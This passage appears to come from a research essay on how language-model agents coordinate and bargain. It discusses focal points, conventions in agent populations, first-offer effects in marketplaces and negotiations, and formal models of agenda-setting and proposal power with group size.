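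More capable models did not consistently play that game better. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters played it well, while a far larger and generally more capable one did not. But newer models have done much better in other games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program for playing a cooperative game, test it against itself and revise it. They then paired it with programs from separate runs. In one layout of a cooking game, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 points with copies of themselves and 196 with programs from other runs. Agents trained with a standard self-play method scored 172 and 36 in the same two pairings.

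Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, and the best results came from pairing Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra. Weaker models did worse. When asked instead to write programs that scored highly with their own copies, more capable models again did better, though these programs lost more when paired with strangers. This suggests that capable models can fit a convention to the goal they are given, and it gives more reason than the Amsterdam and Nottingham results to expect more capable models to do better with focal points. But both players always received the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

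### Conventions that form over repeated contact

Agents can also develop a focal point by interacting with one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of 24 agents running the same model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions and didn't know it belonged to a group.

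With three of the four models, all agents in the group used the same letter by about round 15 (each round is 24 pairings). Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agreed in a similar number of rounds. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 almost always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so successful letters spread through the group.

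This process could favour one letter even when individual agents didn't. At the start, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it responded differently to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped. All 40 groups ended up using M.

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The favoured letter is the one groups settled on more often when starting from scratch.

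| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any pressure. A single agent in a five-party negotiation is 20% of the group, so some of these thresholds look low enough to matter in bargaining. But the committed agents had influence because they never changed their choice, which takes no particular ability. Both letters also had the same payoff, so the others lost nothing by switching. Agents would presumably resist more if the new convention left them with a smaller share.

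In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that these conventions may not have arisen spontaneously. The simulation's rule for keeping a matched word makes further matches more likely, and the models may have learned from their training data how such games usually go. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the matched word as the best move after a match.

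Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this advice would work against agreement in a group, because different pairs would match on different letters and then stick to them. Every model they asked also responded as if it had only one opponent. They add that an agent following a memorised script should not give up an established convention when a minority presses for another. I find the reply convincing on that last point, although the models' exposure to such games in training could still have made agreement easier. The experiment can't show whether agents would converge in the same way when their preferences conflict, which is the more important question for bargaining.

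Group size affects which convention a group adopts. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded how likely models were to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Larger groups settled more predictably on the favoured word. With GPT-4o agents and one pair of words, the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Below that size, a few early matches could decide the outcome, so a party that acts early may have more influence in a small group.

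The favoured word also differed between models. Groups running on Qwen or Microsoft's Phi settled on "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Single agents had almost identical preferences, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed this difference. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) covers groups of 20 to 500 agents on three newer models and reports that the majority influenced each agent about as strongly in large groups as in small ones, or slightly more strongly.

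### When the parties want different outcomes

In the experiments so far, a match generally gave everyone the same reward, so a more capable agent had little reason to prefer a focal point that favoured itself. The Bargaining Table, which Aharon and colleagues also used, involves a conflict of interest, but it has only two players. Each has a square on a 9 by 9 board scattered with disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two squares. If they agree about a disk, the player whose square they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

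One of the boards has five disks worth 12 points in total. Each player can assign them in 32 ways, which makes 1,024 combinations, and only 32 of these avoid conflict. Giving each disk to the nearer player is one of the 32, and happens to give each player 6 points. If both players claim every disk, each loses 2.4 points.

GPT-oss models played ten such boards against the recorded choices of university students. The table shows average total payoffs for the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter models under four prompts.

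| Added instruction | 20B: model | 20B: person | 120B: model | 120B: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Maximise your own payoff | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| Anticipate the other player | 24.3 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 33.3 |

With no added instruction, the larger model earned no more for itself than the smaller one, but the person's payoff was 70% higher. Payoffs depend on both the disks each side wins and the penalties for disputed disks. When both players claim everything, each loses 20.8 points, so the disks must be worth 104 in total. Disks worth about 41 points were therefore in dispute with the smaller model, and about 31 with the larger one. The larger model won disks worth about 35 points, compared with 37 for the smaller one, but its lower penalties made up the difference. The person's disks rose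 from about 27 points to 38.

Telling either model to maximise its own payoff lowered that payoff. The instruction to anticipate the other player also told the model to prefer disks that the other player was unlikely to want. This instruction helped the person paired with either model but lowered the smaller model's payoff by about 4 points. Longer reasoning made little difference.

The larger model could have scored more points. Against the same recorded choices, a fixed rule that claimed every disk earned 37.5 points, while the person lost 11. That rule benefited from opponents who couldn't react, and it would do badly against another player who also claimed everything. But a rule that gave each disk to the nearer player also scored higher than the larger model, with 31.7 points for the rule's side and 33.9 for the person. As in the grid experiments with people, closeness was a useful cue,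 and the model didn't make full use of it.

Shared training can therefore help agents agree on what stands out, and in some games more capable models coordinate better with strangers. But none of these studies shows a more capable model choosing a focal point for its own benefit. In the one game where it could have, most of the gain from using a larger model went to the other player.

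## How opening proposals become final agreements

Agents that can talk can create a focal point by making a proposal, which stands out simply because someone has made it. They don't have to rely on everyone independently noticing the same option. A proposal becomes the default if the talks keep returning to it unless someone moves the group away. A default proposal differs from a fallback payoff, which the parties receive if they fail to agree. An agent whose proposals often become the default could gain an advantage, perhaps even in a large group.

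Final agreements do often resemble opening proposals. But the resemblance can arise in at least three ways, which have different implications for large groups.

### Three reasons an opening can stick

Suppose A opens a negotiation over 100 points by asking for 60, and B eventually accepts 40. One explanation is anchoring. B would otherwise have suggested an even split, but B's counteroffers start from A's number and don't move far enough away from it. Another is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. B was willing to accept anything above 35 and didn't look for more. A third is coordination. B would like more than 40, but 60–40 is the only division they have both discussed, and each expects the other to come back to it. This is Schelling's explanation, with the opening proposal as the focal point.

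The three mechanisms lead to different predictions when the negotiation changes.

| Change | Anchoring | Satisficing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parties, who must all accept | Weaker effect if other offers soon follow | Weaker, because the opening must be good enough for everyone | Stronger, because there are more divisions to choose among |
| Opener chosen at random | Whoever opens gains | Whoever opens gains | Whoever opens gains, if everyone sees the same opening |
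| Author of the draft hidden | No change | No change, unless parties accept less from some authors | Weaker if the draft stood out because of its author |
| Opening already rejected | Still affects later offers | No further effect | Still matters until another draft replaces it |

Choosing the opener at random helps to separate ability from position, though it doesn't distinguish between the mechanisms. Over many games, each party opens about equally often, so the gains and losses from going first cancel out. If one agent still does better on average, it must be making better proposals or responding better to the other parties' proposals.

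### One draft that everyone amends

Diplomats sometimes create a default proposal on purpose. In *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), Howard Raiffa describes the single negotiating text, an approach associated with the law professor Roger Fisher. The parties criticise one draft, usually a mediator's, instead of trading rival proposals. The mediator revises it repeatedly until no further change would be acceptable to everyone. Nobody has to like the first version, because its purpose is to give the parties something to improve together.

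American mediators used this method with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, going through about 23 drafts in 13 days. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, opened with his own paper, which the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, rejected. The talks came to centre on an American draft that appeared several days later. Both sides' willingness to work from the mediators' text mattered more in setting the default than who went first. This fits an explanation based on coordination better than one based on anchoring.

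Camp David had only two opposing sides, while the United Nations conference on the law of the sea had around 150 states. In 1975, the conference's committee chairs gave delegates an informal single negotiating text to work from. With that many parties, comparing every proposal with every other would have been nearly impossible.

A drafter has influence because improvements start from the draft. Suppose A, B and C can share 100 points, but the first draft gives A 30 and the others 10 each, leaving 50 points unused. If they then split every improvement evenly, A ends up with 46⅔ points, and B and C with 26⅔ each. Had the draft given each of them 10 points, they would have ended up with 33⅓ each. The draft helps A as much as the fallback payoff of 20 did in the earlier Nash example. But A has no such fallback here, and B and C could refuse to treat the draft as a starting point.

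In practice, refusing a draft can be difficult. A party that objects to a clause has to suggest another one, and reopening one clause invites the other parties to reopen theirs. But the drafters at Camp David and in the law of the sea talks were mediators and chairs. Parties would probably be more suspicious of a draft from someone who stood to gain from it.

### When the first acceptable offer wins

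The clearest example of satisficing by language-model agents comes from a simulated market. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents shopped for customers who wanted, for instance, a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive priced proposals and pay for one. It was told to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

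Bansal and colleagues recorded whether these agents accepted the first, second or third proposal they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, the agents accepted the first one 60–100% of the time, and often accepted later ones only 0–7% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first proposal in some conditions. The researchers report that responding first gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In their mildest case, however, the ratio was only 4.5, as GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

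When search results listed three identical businesses, the more advanced models chose each about equally often, so they weren't just favouring whatever they read first. Order mattered when proposals arrived over time, because an agent that buys as soon as it gets an acceptable offer never compares it with later ones. Bansal and colleagues call this "anchoring" but also describe it as satisficing, which seems more accurate because the first proposal could be accepted without influencing the terms of any later one.

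The researchers also describe the advantage as one of speed over quality, but if the competing proposals were equally good, customers lost nothing by accepting the first one. Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that customers lose out. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents contacted unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early proposals, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

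In this market, the business that replies fastest has the advantage, so a more capable agent could lose the sale to a weaker one if it reasons for longer before replying.

### Whether the first number moves the last

To test for anchoring, researchers need to change the opening offer and see whether the agreement changes too. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents haggling over a camera. The seller opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another, and the buyer made the first offer in a third. The table shows the average final prices.

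| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Lowering the opening price by $30 lowered the final price by $5 to $15, so bargaining removed at least half of the difference. Two of the three buyers did better still when they made the first offer, but the third, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse. These are old models, and the buyers may not have made a mistake, since a buyer could reasonably take a lower opening price as a sign that the seller will accept less.

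Opening and final terms can also match closely without any anchoring. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, only the buyer had information about whether demand would be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). When buyers opened, the correlation between opening and final quantities was 0.911. But buyers opened with an average request of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, and their final orders should differ in the same way even without anchoring. Among buyers with the same expected demand, the correlation was only 0.349 for high demand and 0.310 for low demand.

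Sellers, who didn't know the demand, opened at about 60 units on average. When they opened, the correlation was just 0.164. Opening payments predicted final payments better. Among buyers with the same expected demand, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.69 when the buyer opened and 0.48 to 0.73 when the seller did. Anchoring may explain some of this, but the figures combine nine models that each bargained with a copy of itself. If one model opens low as a buyer and concedes easily as a seller, its games will have low openings and low final payments even if the opening has no influence.

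The parties' shares of the surplus are a better measure of who gained from going first. Buyers received 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, so opening gained them only 1.3 percentage points.

The size of a model's opening demand may have mattered more than whether it went first. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82–92% of the surplus in its first offers. Against two other companies' flagship models, it ended up with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, an average of about 57%. When Gemini bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got 53.9%, presumably because both sides bargained equally hard. This is some evidence that a skilled agent can gain from its opening offers. But Gemini also differed from the other models in how readily it conceded, so its opening offers may not explain the whole advantage.

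Understanding the other party might also help an agent choose a good opening or resist a bad one. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. In some versions, one or both agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. In their written reasoning, these informed agents identified the other side's priorities accurately and early.

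Agents that had information about the other side didn't use it well. Scores ran from 0, for the worst deal an agent could accept, to 1, for its ideal deal. When only the seller had this information, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without getting something comparable in return. Requiring both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in exchange didn't make the agreements more efficient.

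In 123 sales of the same type of car, the final price was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price, and much more closely related to the first price proposed. The opening price in these sales therefore can't have mattered mainly because it revealed how much the agents cared about price. But the researchers didn't set the opening prices, so something else could have influenced both the opening and the final price. The main experiments used only Qwen3-235B, although the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

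### Agents that keep returning to an early plan

When agents bargain repeatedly, their first workable agreement can become the default for later rounds. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied this in 720 games between two agents that shared a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent needed particular combinations of resources for projects that only it could see. In each of four rounds, the agents sent up to five messages each, then placed their orders separately. If their orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both scored zero.

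The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each could find the best joint allocation when it worked alone and had all the information, so the puzzles weren't too hard for them.

In games where the projects stayed the same, pairs repeated their exact previous allocation in 46.5% of rounds. Repeating is sensible if the allocation was already the best one available. But in the 339 cases where a pair had stayed within the supply and could still have done better, it repeated the same allocation 29.2% of the time. Pairs almost never repeated an allocation that had exceeded the supply. This pattern is what satisficing would predict, since a satisficing agent keeps a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

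Coordination could also explain the repetition. If one agent changes its order and the other doesn't, they may exceed the supply and both score zero, so it's safer to keep a plan they both remember. When one agent lost its memory between rounds, pairs repeated poor allocations 15.9% of the time, compared with 40.7% when both remembered. Anchoring could also explain this difference, since an agent can't be anchored to a number it has forgotten.

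In 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, telling both agents about each other's projects raised the rate of this repetition from 23.1% to 46.7%. If the agents had stuck to poor plans only because they didn't know what the other needed, this information should have reduced it.

Both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those a better joint allocation was available. Full information reduced the share of rounds with an equal split and a poor result from 5.0% to 1.7%. The agents seem to have used equal splits as a focal point when they knew little about each other, and often abandoned them once they could see a better allocation.

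Yao and colleagues also studied explicit proposals about what the other agent should take. These appeared in 12.9% of rounds, typically in the opening message, before the agents had exchanged any information. In the first round of games where the projects stayed the same, the other agent followed 20.4% of them exactly. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of these proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

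Among first-round proposals, 12.2% led to the best joint result after the other agent followed them, and 8.2% led to a poor one. The researchers call this deference costly because of the poor results, but about 60% of the proposals that agents followed led to the best joint result, compared with roughly 52% of all rounds in the study. Deference looks more harmful in games where the projects changed every round, where only about 41% of followed proposals led to the best result.

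A plan that favours one agent can also persist from round to round. The agents could have taken turns getting the larger payoff, but the higher earner changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time. However, a language model that reviewed the conversations identified an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds in which orders exceeded supply.

### From two parties to many

So far, the evidence about language models comes from pairs of agents or from one buyer choosing among sellers, where a single acceptance closes a deal. A demanding opening is riskier when several parties have to accept.

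*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) shows that aggressive first offers are already risky when an entrepreneur bargains with investors. They led to better terms for the party that made them if there was an agreement, but made an agreement less likely. Suppose each responder accepts an equal split 95% of the time, but accepts a proposal that gives the opener 1.2 times an equal share only 85% of the time. The responders vote once, independently, and everyone gets nothing if the proposal fails. The table shows the opener's average payoff out of 100 points.

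| Group and voting rule | Opener proposes an equal split | Opener asks for 1.2 times an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, both must accept | 47.5 | 51.0 |
| Five parties, all must accept | 16.3 | 12.5 |
| Five parties, three votes needed | 20.0 | 23.7 |

The demanding opening helps the opener in the two-party negotiation, but not in the group of five that needs unanimity. It does help in the group of five under majority rule, because the opener needs only two of the other four votes. The opener might do even better by offering nothing to the parties whose votes it doesn't need.

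In open talks the others can make counterproposals, so speaking first is less valuable than a formal right to decide what the group votes on. Any benefit of speaking first goes to the first speaker regardless of skill. Suppose that in a group of five, the agent that opens gains 10 points and each of the others loses 2.5. An agent that opens a fifth of the time gains nothing on average, while one that opens half the time gains an average of 3.75 points. A stronger model would therefore have to open more often than the others, or write better openings, to gain an advantage. If an experiment always lets the same agent start, or scripts the opening deal, as some six-party games do, its results may not separate the value of a position from the ability of a model.

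One benchmark, *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), includes groups of three. Five agents each managed a private calendar and arranged a series of meetings, each attended by three of them. A meeting succeeded only if all three entered it in the same time slot, and moving existing appointments carried a penalty. Depending on the model and how the penalties were set, 77–93% of an agent's meetings succeeded, but on average the agents disrupted their calendars more than the best schedule required. Groups of three can therefore settle on a plan that works without finding the best one, much as the pairs did. However, these agents were largely cooperating, and we can't tell from the averages whether they settled on the first plan proposed.

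Agents in larger groups don't always accept the first tolerable offer. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each trader could accept the best current offer or post a better one. Six trades per round would have been efficient, but markets of GPT-5.4 agents averaged 2.2 to 3.8 because the agents often improved their offers by a cent at a time instead of accepting. Markets of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini averaged 5.5 to 6.2 trades.

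The GPT-5.4 traders did almost the opposite of the shopping agents that bought from whoever replied first. Traders who can see prices changing have a reason to wait, whereas a shopper with a complete proposal can finish its task immediately. So satisficing seems to depend on the setting as well as the model. High acceptance rates in a shopping task are therefore weak evidence of how agents would respond to a draft in a group negotiation.

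Researchers could test whether a stronger model benefits from its drafts by giving the same draft to groups of different sizes and varying which model they name as its author. If the draft did equally well under every name, the author's reputation would not explain its success. They could then hide the names, randomize the speaking order, and compare drafts written by stronger and weaker models to see whether the stronger models' drafts lead to larger shares for their authors.

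## How the right to propose creates an advantage, and what group size does to it

In open talks, an opening proposal has influence only until someone replaces it. Many formal procedures prevent others from replacing it by giving one party, the agenda setter, sole control over which offer goes to a vote. We can use theory to calculate the value of that right for a group of any size, but whether the value rises or falls as the group grows depends on how we measure it.

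### One agenda setter and a single vote

Suppose A is the agenda setter in a group of three that can share 100 points. A makes one offer, and if it fails, B and C each get a fallback payoff of 20 while A gets nothing. Under unanimity, A can offer B and C 20 each and keep 60, since neither would do better by voting no. In practice, A might have to add a point to each offer to break the tie. Under majority rule, A needs only one other vote, so it can give B 20, keep 80 and leave C with nothing. C is then worse off than if the group had reached no agreement.

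With the same fallback payoffs, the Nash solution would give A 20 points, and B and C 40 each. Under unanimity, sole control of the offer therefore gives A 40 points more than the Nash solution, even though B and C can each veto the deal. The worse their fallbacks, the more A can keep. If B and C would get 5 points each without a deal, A keeps 90 under unanimity and 95 under majority rule. A's own fallback doesn't affect these amounts, as long as A prefers the deal to it.

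Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed this model for local budget referendums. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law sets the budget, which might be the same as last year's or zero. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official wants the largest budget that can pass.

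Suppose the median voter's ideal budget is 100 and this voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The voter will accept anything up to 120 if the fallback is 80, and anything up to 160 if it is 40. Romer and Rosenthal prove that as long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that the setter can pass. Most voters may therefore be better off if the setter can levy some tax without their approval, because this raises the fallback, so the setter has less to threaten them with.

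Until 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget often had very little money to fall back on, or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the guarantee sharply limited the setters' ability to get large budgets approved by threatening voters with the fallback.

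The setter's power comes from the lack of any competing proposal, so the argument also applies to large groups, such as thousands of voters in a referendum. But Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows what the voters want. A setter who has to guess must either offer more than necessary or risk losing the vote, so a party that judges the others' preferences well could gain more from the same position.

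### A new proposer after every failure

Most groups can keep bargaining after they reject an offer, and someone else may then get to propose. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, studied such a game. In each round, a random draw picks one of n parties to propose a division of the total, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the total shrinks and a new draw follows. As before, δ is the fraction of a point's value that remains after one round of delay.

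To find what the proposer can keep, assume that n is odd and that the parties are identical and ignore the history of the bargaining. Each party then has the same expected share before the draw. If the first proposal passes, nothing is lost to delay, so the expected shares add up to the whole total and each is 1/n.

A party that helps to vote down a proposal can expect 1/n again in the next round, which is worth δ/n now. This is its continuation value, what it expects to get if the group rejects the current offer and bargaining goes on. It votes yes to anything at least that good, so each vote costs the proposer δ/n. Under majority rule, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides its own. It buys exactly that many, which makes a minimum winning coalition, a coalition with just enough votes to pass the proposal. The other parties get nothing. The proposer's share is therefore

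1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay all n − 1 of the others, and its share is

1 − δ(n − 1)/n.

These shares are consistent with an expected share of 1/n. For example, with three parties, majority rule and no discounting (δ = 1), the proposer keeps two thirds and gives one third to a partner. Each party has a one-in-three chance of proposing and a one-in-three chance of being the partner, so its expected share is (1/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3.

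The table shows how results under majority rule change with group size when δ is 1. The lead is again measured against the average opponent, and the average here includes opponents who get nothing.

| Parties | Proposer's share | Equal-share multiple | Points above an equal share | Lead, in points out of 100 | Expected share before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 33 | 50 | 0.33 |
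| 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 44 | 50 | 0.11 |

So the proposer's advantage shrinks with group size if we measure it by raw share, grows if we measure it against an equal share, and doesn't change if we measure it by the lead. Teachers of the model have drawn opposite conclusions from it. The study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011) take the derivative of the proposer's share and conclude that larger legislatures reduce proposal power. Squintani's lecture notes, *Models of Elections*, state that the proposer's advantage increases with the number of legislators.

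The constant lead is the difference between what a party gets as the proposer and what it can expect if the draw picks someone else. Under majority rule it is 1 − δ/2, which doesn't depend on n. A party in a group of nine therefore has as much to gain from becoming the proposer as a party in a group of three, although its ordinary expected share is only a third as large. Under unanimity, the lead is 1 − δ, which is zero if delay doesn't reduce payoffs. *Competing for Proposal Rights* (Baranski and Reuben, 2023) studies how voting rules affect the incentive to compete for the right to propose. These formulas imply that this incentive should be stronger under majority rule.

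The unanimity formula is equivalent to δ/n + (1 − δ), so the proposer gets the same amount as everyone else, plus what a round of delay would have destroyed. When δ is 0.9, that extra is 10 points out of 100 in a group of any size. It gives the proposer 1.2 times an equal share in a group of three and 1.8 times in a group of nine. If delay destroys nothing, a proposer who needs everyone's consent has no advantage in this model. That may be nearly the case for software agents.

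The last column of the table matters most for the claim about stronger models. With a random proposer, the gains and losses from proposing cancel out over many games, as they do with a random opener, so each party's expected share is 1/n however large the proposer's advantage. The bargaining model assumes identical parties, so it shows how much is at stake in each draw of the proposer, but not who would benefit from greater ability.

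If the parties take history into account, patient ones can again sustain any division they all expect, as in Shaked's example. According to the study notes, Baron and Ferejohn's condition for this is at least five parties and a δ above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)). The threshold again falls with group size, from 0.875 for five parties to about 0.69 for nine. Theorists tend to choose the equilibrium described above because it is simple, which is an argument about focal points.

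### Rules that weaken the first proposer

Small changes to the procedure can reduce or reverse the proposer's advantage. Baron and Ferejohn also analysed an open rule, under which another party can offer an amendment before the proposal comes to a vote. The proposer then has a reason to give a share to more of the others, because this makes it less likely that the next party to speak will offer an amendment.

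Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared the two procedures experimentally and found more equal divisions and longer delays when people could propose amendments (the open rule). Under both rules, the proposer got more than the other members of the coalition. Britz and Gersbach (2026) reworked the theory in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found that it predicts longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn originally thought. The right to amend therefore offers less protection against unequal divisions than their analysis suggested. This matters for language-model agents that negotiate by exchanging messages, because their talks usually resemble the open rule more than a take-it-or-leave-it vote.

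In Kim (2017), a party whose proposal fails can't propose again. Under this rule, the first proposer's share doesn't depend on the size of the group, whether decisions require a majority or unanimity. After a failure, the other n − 1 parties can expect to divide everything among themselves, because the failed proposer has nothing left to threaten them with. Their continuation values therefore add up to δ. The first proposer has to give up all of that under unanimity, keeping 1 − δ, and half of it under majority rule, keeping 1 − δ/2.

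With three parties and a δ of 0.9, this leaves the first proposer under unanimity with 10 points and the others with 45 each. Going first is a serious handicap here, even though the first proposer has the same formal power over the offer as in Baron and Ferejohn's game. The two games differ in what happens to the first proposer after a rejection. Proposal power depends on everyone's prospects if the offer fails, including the proposer's own chance of getting another turn.

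### When today's agreement becomes tomorrow's fallback

So far, the fallback payoffs have come from outside the bargaining. But in many continuing arrangements, such as budgets and contracts that renew automatically, the old agreement stays in force until the parties replace it. Kalandrakis (2001), in *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games*, analysed a case in which three parties divide a new 100 points each period. A random draw picks the proposer, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. If it fails, the parties divide the points as they did in the previous period.

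In the equilibrium that Kalandrakis found, whoever is the proposer eventually takes all 100 points in every period, for any starting division and any degree of patience. This happens even though a party that got a decent share last time can insist on keeping it.

Suppose the last division gave A 70 points, B 30 and C nothing, and A is now the proposer. A proposes to take everything, and C votes for it because C gets nothing this period either way and gains later from B's loss. If C becomes the next proposer, it will have to give B 30 points for a vote if the old division is still in place, but it will be able to take all 100 if A has taken everything, because B will have nothing to protect. With a δ of 0.9, voting yes is worth about 10 points to C in future payoffs. If the draw picked B instead of A, B would also propose to take everything.

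If the draw picks C instead, C gives B the same 30 points and takes A's 70. A now has nothing, and the next draw again has a two-in-three chance of picking someone who can take everything. From a division in which one party has nothing, it takes 1.5 periods on average for someone to take everything. If all three start with something, it can take one period more, so Kalandrakis gives 2.5 periods as the longest expected wait. Once one party has everything, the other two have nothing to lose, so any later proposer can also take everything.

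A larger committee doesn't slow this down. Kalandrakis later extended the result to larger groups and unequal chances of proposing, and found that the proposer takes everything in all periods except possibly the first two. Suppose that in a group of five, three parties share the total and two have nothing. If one of the three proposes, the two with nothing provide the votes it needs without receiving a share. If one of the two with nothing proposes, the other votes for it without receiving a share, and it has to give a share to only one more party. That leaves three parties with nothing, so any proposer can take the whole amount in the following period. With three parties, by contrast, the draw could in principle keep picking whichever one has nothing, so there is no fixed limit on how long it takes before a proposer gets everything.

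The proposer in these games changes at random, so parties with the same chance of being picked still do equally well over time. But if one party always makes the proposals, it eventually gets everything in every period, and the others keep voting for this. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a better fallback protected voters from the proposer. Here, a permanent proposer can gradually dismantle the fallback, because each unequal agreement lets it win votes for the next one by offering little.

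The result depends on every party voting for a proposal that gives it nothing, in return for a better position later. It predicts how perfectly calculating players would vote, and people generally don't vote that way. It may be more informative about software agents, if they calculate this way and don't object to an unequal result.

### How much people take when they can propose

The main predictions of Baron and Ferejohn's model are that proposals pass at once, that the proposer offers shares to just enough members to win the vote, and that the proposer keeps most of the total. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, tested these predictions by pooling data from all the majority-rule experiments on the model through 2018. They found the first two roughly right, since most groups agreed without delay and minimum winning coalitions were the most common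 type.

The third prediction is right about the direction but not the amount. Proposers asked for more than they offered the others, but usually for far less than the model allows. In a 2020 version of the paper, Baranski and Morton say their estimate of the proposer's share gives the theory little support. Under the theory, the share should also fall as the parties become more patient. They found only weak statistical evidence of this, and only after people had played the game many times, from about the eleventh repetition in groups of five and the thirteenth in groups of three.

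When people can talk, the results move closer to the theory and the proposer gets more. Responders could equally use talk to join forces against the proposer, but in games played only once, most messages pass privately between the proposer and possible partners, and in most of them the sender lobbies for their own interests. A responder who fears exclusion has a reason to offer their vote for less than the other responders would, and the proposer then learns how small a share a responder will accept.

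Proposers probably hold back because they fear rejection and what may follow. Baranski and Morton found that after a failed vote, people retaliated against the proposer and those who had supported the proposal, typically by giving them less in the next round. The theory that assumes no memory rules out such retaliation. If proposers expect it, a modest demand may be sensible rather than a failure to see how much power they have.

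### Groups of three and groups of seven

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, had 101 students at Oxford play the game 15 times each, in groups of either three or seven and under either majority rule or unanimity. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50, and every failed vote halved the amount (δ = 0.5). To collect more data, Miller and Vanberg had everyone propose a division and vote on all the proposals, then picked one proposal at random to count.

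The table compares what proposers asked for in the first round with what the formulas predict.

| Group and voting rule | Predicted share | Average demand | Predicted multiple | Actual multiple | Proposals that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, majority | 83% | 40% | 2.5 | 1.21 | 88% |
| Seven, majority | 79% | 25% | 5.5 | 1.75 | 75% |
| Three, unanimity | 67% | 36% | 2.0 | 1.07 | 74% |
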